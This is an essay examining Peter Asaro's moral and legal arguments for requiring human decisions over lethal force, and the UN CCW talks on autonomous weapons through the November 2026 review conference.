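Remote control will not work everywhere. Sparrow gives the example of submarines, which have to stay out of contact to avoid detection. Using the software as an adviser is a better idea, but if it is right more often than the soldier, he will often be wrong to overrule it, and if he never does, he is back to rubber-stamping. He improves on the software only when he has information it lacks, so Asaro needs his condition about information here too.

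Some evidence comes from Project Maven, the American programme that brought AI into targeting. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia reduced harm to civilians. Maven helps people choose targets, so it is closer to Asaro's adviser than to Arkin's robot. The finding doesn't refute either man, since better software might reduce harm, but it doesn't support the assumption that adding AI makes targeting more humane.

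Sparrow also doubts the governor because it relies on ethics being a set of clear rules with a clear order of priority, whereas whether an attack is lawful depends on context. For example, a tank may be an old one in a playground with children climbing on it, and a warship with its guns destroyed may look the same on radar as one that can still fight. But he thinks the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics have admitted. At sea, for instance, there may be few civilians to confuse with the target.

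### Inevitability and small steps

The American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued in 2012 that autonomous weapons were inevitable and would arrive gradually. They thought a ban would be unworkable, and also ethically questionable if more precise weapons could spare civilians.

Asaro replies, drawing on the history of technology, that inventions such as the light bulb look inevitable only afterwards, when people have forgotten the failed attempts and the power companies that had to exist before anyone could use a bulb. Even if engineers can build a weapon, armies need not adopt it, and states can ban a weapon that is already in use. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions did not eliminate either weapon, but they made both harder to sell at a profit and more politically damaging to use. He adds that calling a weapon inevitable discourages people from asking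 whether they want it.

Anderson and Waxman suggest that the result will be acceptable because each small step towards it seemed acceptable. Asaro treats this as a slippery slope argument in reverse. He thinks that if the result is unacceptable, states should look for a principle for deciding where to stop, and he proposes requiring a human decision for each use of force.

Anderson and Waxman correctly predicted that armies would move toward autonomous weapons in small steps. Armies adopted software that ranked targets and kept a human to approve them, so they could approach autonomy without openly breaking Asaro's rule that a human must make each decision to kill. His conditions for a proper decision have therefore become more useful than the rule.

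Anderson and Waxman also said that the moral objection was hard to debate, because it "stops with a moral principle that one either accepts or does not". Asaro answers that the principle is already implicit in IHL, whose drafters wrote it for human fighters. This is his weakest reply, because the drafters had no other kind of fighter to write for, just as early traffic laws assumed a human driver. An old law that assumes a human will act does not thereby prohibit a machine from acting, and Asaro's wish for a treaty that makes the rule explicit suggests that he saw the difficulty.

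### The dispute over dignity

Asaro's 2012 paper mentions dignity near the end, in a sentence that lists it with morality, justice and law. Critics have nevertheless taken that sentence as a standard statement of the view that autonomous weapons violate human dignity. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, Kahn (2022) quotes it as an "admirably clear" example of what he calls Prohibitionism.

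Ariadna Pop, a Swiss diplomat with a doctorate in philosophy, considers two meanings of "dignity" in *Autonomous weapon systems a threat to human dignity* (2018), a post on an ICRC blog. If dignity comes from our capacity to make our own choices, as philosophers influenced by Kant hold, then every weapon violates it, because a rifle ends a person's choices as thoroughly as a robot does. If dignity is a high rank that all humans share, being killed by something of lower rank might be an insult, but being killed by a virus would then be an insult too. She recommends leaving the word out of the debate.

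Her first point is strong, but in her second she overlooks the person who sends the machine. Ordinarily nobody sends a virus, but a commander who lets a machine choose whom to kill may be showing contempt for its targets.

Dieter Birnbacher, a German philosopher, also wants to narrow the meaning of dignity. In *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?* (2016), he links it to basic human rights. Amanda Sharkey gives a fuller account of his objections in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018). He applies dignity only to individuals, so he rejects the claim that delegating decisions to kill degrades humanity as a whole. He also complains that some writers use the word for the whole of morality. He accepts that living under unpredictable weapons could cause civilians enough dread to violate their dignity, but drones and missiles can cause the same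 dread.

Sharkey agrees that autonomous weapons can violate dignity in several ways and that other weapons do too. She supports a ban but advises campaigners to use several arguments, including the dangers to international stability. This is good advice for Asaro, whose argument about judgement and responsibility would still hold without the word "dignity".

Sparrow tries to defend the intuition by asking what respect a fighter owes an enemy. He concludes that the case for calling autonomous weapons evil in themselves is weaker than some critics claim, but still strong enough to justify a ban.

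Kahn's challenge is harder to meet because he grants that dignity matters. He imagines a university using a robot to exterminate vermin in a derelict building. Nobody objects, but many people would if the robot were killing humans, and Kahn accepts that using it on them might express contempt. He then imagines an officer who must capture a position in a just war. The only soldiers available would probably attack civilians, while an advanced autonomous weapon would almost always tell civilians from combatants. Kahn thinks the officer may use the weapon, and must use it if taking the position would also prevent mass atrocities. He reasons that failing to protect civilians is a worse offence against dignity than showing contempt for enemy soldiers. In a third case the soldiers are disciplined but the weapon is even more accurate, and Kahn again thinks that dignity requires using the weapon.

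Asaro could reply that Kahn has left out an option, which is for the disciplined soldiers to use the same software as an adviser. That might protect the civilians and still leave the decision to kill to a human. But if the enemy has jammed communications and only the machine can reach the position, that option disappears, and Asaro has to say whether protecting the civilians matters more than having a human decide.

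### What machines can do and what they may do

Asaro's argument combines a prediction about computers with a moral claim. In 2012 he expected weapons to have "highly limited capabilities for learning" at best. He wrote that no known algorithm could draw insight from contradictory legal arguments, and that this might be impossible. Much of this prediction is now out of date. By 2026 language models could interpret a statute, argue both sides of a case and explain why a precedent did not apply, and they had learned to do this from examples rather than programmed rules.

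An AI system's skill with legal texts does not show that a weapon could recognise a wounded soldier through smoke while an enemy was trying to deceive it. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) warns that armies are adopting AI faster than they are testing it. Poor testing is a reason to delay using these weapons, but it could not justify a permanent ban if the testing improved.

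Asaro says that, morally, no level of performance would make a machine an acceptable replacement for a human in decisions about a person's rights. Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons: Put Human Dignity First*, recommend leading with this kind of argument because it is less open to "technological fixes". They also point out that objecting to machines because they can't tell civilians from soldiers seems to imply that any attack that kills only soldiers is acceptable.

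If an autonomous weapon killed half as many civilians as the best human-controlled alternative, Asaro's rule would still forbid it, and more civilians would die. He usually avoids this choice by proposing that the machine advise a human instead. By 2025 he was telling UN delegates that any life lost to an algorithm's decision is "by definition" taken arbitrarily. Evidence can't refute a claim that is true by definition, but someone who cares mainly about the number of deaths has no reason to accept it.

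### Police robots

Asaro wrote in 2012 that the same principle covered policing, crowd control, border control and guarding prisoners. His 2016 paper on policing, "Hands Up, Don't Shoot!", was addressed to researchers who design how people and robots interact. He argued that engineers might teach a robot to recognise raised hands, but that the legal limits on police force involve much subtler judgements. He asked them to adopt a moratorium on designing robots that use violent or lethal force against people.

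Asaro's argument from due process is much stronger for policing than for war. A soldier may kill someone for being an enemy, but a police officer may generally kill only in response to an immediate threat to life, and the suspect keeps the right to a trial. An officer may also shoot in self-defence, which cannot justify a robot's use of force because it has no life to protect.

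## The campaign for a treaty and the UN talks, 2013 to November 2026

Asaro's rule that a human must decide each use of lethal force does not bind armies until states accept it. In April 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations, including ICRAC, launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to press for a ban. A year later, governments began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Asaro has spoken at these talks since 2014, usually for ICRAC. In a statement ICRAC published in March 2019, he welcomed delegates' shift from defining the technology to discussing how people should control it.

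### Public conscience as a source of law

In 2012 Asaro had argued that the law of war already implied a duty of human judgement. In "Jus nascendi, Robotic Weapons and the Martens Clause" (2016), he turned to the case for making new law. *Jus nascendi* is Latin for, roughly, "law being born". The Russian delegate Friedrich Martens proposed the Martens Clause at the Hague peace conference of 1899. Under the clause, people whom no treaty protects still have the protection of custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Asaro treats it as a guide to how the law should develop in response to weapons that earlier drafters did not foresee.

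Asaro would look for public conscience in debate, scholarship, art and protest as well as in opinion polls, because conscience involves moral reflection. This avoids relying on quick answers about weapons people have hardly thought about. But campaigners produce much of the debate, scholarship and protest on this subject, so they would partly be citing their own work as evidence. A government can also accept the clause as law and still deny that it prohibits any particular weapon. The clause is therefore more useful as a reason for states to negotiate, which is how Asaro uses it, than as a ban a court could enforce.

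### The letter to Google

Asaro also tried to influence the companies that build military AI. In early 2018 thousands of Google employees asked the company to leave Project Maven, which it was supplying with software to analyse drone footage. That May ICRAC published an open letter supporting the employees, which Asaro wrote with the technology scholars Lucy Suchman and Lilly Irani. Hundreds of academics signed it, asking Google to leave Maven, stay out of military technology, keep personal data away from military operations and support a treaty on autonomous weapons. They warned that it was a short step from software that picks out targets in drone footage to drones that attack without human supervision.

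Google announced in June 2018 that it would not renew its Maven contract, and it published principles that ruled out work on weapons. The employees had far more to do with this than the academics. The victory was limited, since Maven continued with other contractors and Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025. Campaigners have good reason to keep pressing governments, because a state that wants to leave a treaty normally has to give the other parties formal notice, while a company can rewrite its principles whenever it likes.

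### One objection is enough

The CCW has 128 parties, and they decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a decision. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). In 2023 they told the GGE to write "elements of an instrument" without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be. This let governments draft a text together while disagreeing about whether it should be legally binding.

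The same rule lets a state use procedure to obstruct the talks. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that reports on the talks, recorded that the parties' annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes. Delegates skipped the general debate and went straight to the final report.

Governments that oppose a treaty usually argue that existing law is enough. IHL already prohibits indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, so it also prohibits using an autonomous one that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. The United States set out its case in a working paper of 4 November 2026, which 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) summarises. The US argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armies use them properly, and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. It preferred a non-binding document because states could apply it at once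 and revise it as the technology changed.

The point about revision is fair, since a protocol is slow to amend. But existing law leaves open the questions Asaro has asked since 2012. It does not specify how much an operator must know about a target, how long the operator must have to decide, or whether a person must choose the target. Two governments could promise to obey IHL and still disagree about whether a drone may search a valley for people to attack.

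A better argument for consensus is that a treaty binds only the states that join it. 日本時事新聞 argues that if China, Russia and North Korea stayed out, Japan would accept limits while its neighbours' weapons remained unregulated.

### Asaro's two statements of May 2025

The General Assembly held its own consultations in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025, and Asaro delivered two statements there for ICRAC. His statement on ethics broadly followed the two-tier approach that the ICRC advocates, under which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

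Asaro would let a regulated weapon choose its own targets if they are military objects by nature, such as military vehicles and installations, and if humans can safely supervise the weapon. He would not permit autonomous attacks on civilian objects that have acquired a military use, even where IHL allows the attack. A bridge that an army uses to move its tanks may be a lawful target, but people also cross it to reach a hospital. Someone has to decide how much value to give each use. Asaro argued that any number a programmer assigns to these values is arbitrary, and that training software to learn them from data would be worse because no human would have taken responsibility for them.

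Asaro would also prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Engineers building such a weapon must create a digital profile of the people it should attack, and he described this as "pre-authorising" the moral judgement to kill them. He feared that accepting this on the battlefield would make it more acceptable elsewhere.

The 2025 position is a large concession from his 2012 rule. It would allow a drone to find and destroy a tank, killing the crew, without anyone having chosen that tank. ICRAC's 2014 statement had called on states to give up autonomous weapons altogether. Asaro was speaking for a group and building on a position that many governments could support, so he may have offered a compromise without changing his own mind.

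The concession must also depend on the target's location. A tank parked beside a clinic is still military by nature, but attacking it requires the proportionality judgement that Asaro says no machine can make. Autonomous attacks on tanks would fit his argument only if a human had already established that no civilians were nearby, and only while that remained true.

### Does aiming at people make killing the goal?

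Asaro treated people differently from tanks mainly because he held that killing the enemy is never the real aim of war. Soldiers use force to reduce the enemy's ability to use it against them, and deaths are a means to that end. He argued that targeting a human directly makes that person's destruction "a goal in itself".

Soldiers aim at people too. A sniper may lawfully pick out one man and try to kill him. If aiming at a person were enough to make death the goal, Asaro would have to condemn the sniper as well. He could reply that the sniper's intention is conditional, because he must hold his fire if the man surrenders, but an engineer could give a machine the same condition. How reliably the machine recognised surrender would matter a great deal, but Asaro says questions of performance cannot settle the moral issue. He also holds that machines understand nothing. If so, the machine has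 no goals of its own, and the purpose of the killing is its commander's.

The tank crew raises a different difficulty. Asaro sees an important moral difference between targeting people and targeting a tank while accepting that the people inside may die. Philosophers often distinguish between deaths an attacker intends and deaths he only foresees, but in war this distinction mostly protects civilians, because an army is allowed to kill an enemy crew on purpose. Asaro's view that any life lost to an algorithm's decision is taken arbitrarily would also apply to the crew, even if their deaths were only foreseen.

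His point about pre-authorisation is stronger. A sniper sees the particular man he is about to shoot, while a commander who releases a weapon with a target profile approves deaths before knowing who will match it. Some of those who match may by then have surrendered or been wounded, and others may be farmers carrying tools. A tank profile carries less of this risk because civilians do not drive tanks. This is a good reason to start by prohibiting weapons that target people, although the difference in risk is one of degree and better sensors could narrow it.

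### Testing, data and escalation

In his second statement, Asaro said that engineers do not yet have the methods to verify AI systems for combat, and may never have them. Suitable training data is scarce in a war zone and goes out of date quickly as the enemy adapts, so an army must update the software often. Each substantial update can break something that worked before, so the army must then test the weapon again. An army at war would be tempted to skip these tests.

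Asaro was less convincing on generative AI. He said engineers can manage its false outputs but never eliminate them. The same is true of human soldiers' errors, so the useful comparison is between the error rates of soldiers and AI.

He also warned again that a faulty sensor could set off an unintended war, and added that leaders who overestimate their weapons might strike first. These dangers exist whether or not the target is a person. A drone that sinks a warship by mistake could start a war, even though the ship is military by nature. The technical statement therefore supports tighter limits on attacks against objects than the ethical statement does.

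Another ICRAC member, Matthew Breay Bolton, raised questions related to Asaro's work on liability. He asked the delegates who would pay for medical care if an autonomous drone disabled a civilian, and who would clean up the pollution if an autonomous weapon sank a ship. Weapons treaties have increasingly included duties to provide such care and cleanup over the past three decades, but Bolton said the GGE had not discussed them.

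### Are these weapons already in use?

Bolton also said that autonomous weapons had "not yet been widely deployed". But Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with Robert Sparrow, opens with a warning that AI increasingly directs weapons "with minimal human oversight". Much of this disagreement is about whether systems such as Lavender count as autonomous weapons.

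The best-known possible case of an autonomous attack is from Libya. In 2021, a UN panel of experts reported that drones and other weapons, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, had attacked retreating forces there in 2020. The panel wrote that these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen a target by itself in those attacks, or that it had killed anyone.

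In Ukraine, jamming has given both sides a strong reason to automate. Some drones can lock onto a target that a pilot has picked and finish the attack after the enemy cuts the radio link. By Asaro's definition these are not autonomous weapons, because a person chose the target. But a manufacturer could change the software to let the drone pick the target as well, and an investigator might be unable to tell from the wreckage which version the drone was running. Reports of a first fully autonomous killing are therefore hard to confirm without the drone's records or a witness from the unit that launched it, and compliance with a treaty would be hard to verify for the same reason.

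### The GGE's draft and its weakening

Support for a treaty grew during the GGE's last two years of drafting. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that its draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries supported using the draft as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

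Campaigners also criticised the draft. Article 36 (2025) wanted a clear requirement that users understand a weapon and its likely effects. It also complained that the text hardly dealt with weapons that target people, including the danger that biased designs would discriminate against particular groups. By July 2026 the draft contained several prohibitions, and the ICRC (2026) urged states to keep them.

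The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the report "heavily watered-down" and blames those two countries. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC later said that the group had failed to agree on specific prohibitions or restrictions and had only confirmed general principles of IHL. A ban on weapons with unpredictable behaviour had wide support but was left out of the report.

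The report still contains some useful material. It says states should keep these weapons under responsible human command and control, and limit the targets, duration, area and scale of each operation. They should be able to stop a weapon where feasible, and should guard against biased data and automation bias. The report also says that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines, which the GGE had already agreed in 2019. Asaro would endorse all of this, but an army could probably comply and still use weapons that select people to kill.

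The definition is not fully settled. The GGE described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had required the combination to be "functionally integrated". In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari explains that the older wording excluded things like a military weather station, which may help a missile battery but isn't necessary for firing it. Under the new wording, a sensor might count as part of an autonomous weapon simply because it could contribute to an attack, and states might then have to review its legality.

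The GGE also excluded cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack decide the specific target and the timing. This probably leaves out the Ukrainian drones that attack a target chosen by a pilot. It may also leave out a system like Lavender, even if the officer looks at each name only briefly.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The UN General Assembly does not need consensus. Its resolution 80/57 asked the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". On 29 October 2026 its disarmament committee went further and called on them to proceed to negotiations. The vote was 163 in favour and 5 against, with 9 abstentions, according to 日本時事新聞. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. Asaro could fairly cite this as evidence of public conscience, though diplomats vote on instructions and some governments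 that support a treaty have no prospect of building these weapons.

The vote could not bind the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The main proposals differed on what the GGE should write and how quickly:

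| Mandate | What the GGE would write | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Proposal by Austria and six other states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference document | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

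Løvold describes how the majority gave way during the last night. The proposed protocol became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". Under the text on the screen at about two in the morning of 21 November, states would still negotiate an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate", "prohibitions" and "restrictions", and by 3:30 all three had been removed. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

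The final document does not name the states that objected, and Løvold's account of the closed meeting relies partly on what delegates told each other in the corridors. But the conference president, Julien Thöni, confirmed to AFP that some countries had rejected the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

According to 日本時事新聞, the GGE must now consider how existing law applies, what would help states implement it, and whether the law needs developing. It will then recommend whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol. That recommendation also requires consensus, so any party can block it.

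The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward" (release reproduced in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ministry is right that the GGE has moved from listing elements to writing an instrument. The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist and member of ICRAC, called it a "damp squib outcome that threatens human control and human life". Schwarz and the ICRC have the better case, because the states that resisted binding rules in 2026 gave up nothing and can resist them again in 2028.

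Supporters of a treaty have other routes. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had noted the option of a formal proposal under the convention's own articles. Article 8 allows a majority of the parties, if it numbers at least eighteen, to call a conference on a new protocol, though the states that attended would probably expect to decide by consensus again. Willing governments could also negotiate outside the CCW, as they did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, or use a majority vote in the General Assembly to begin talks. States that voted against the October resolution could then refuse to join the treaty but could no longer stop others from writing it.
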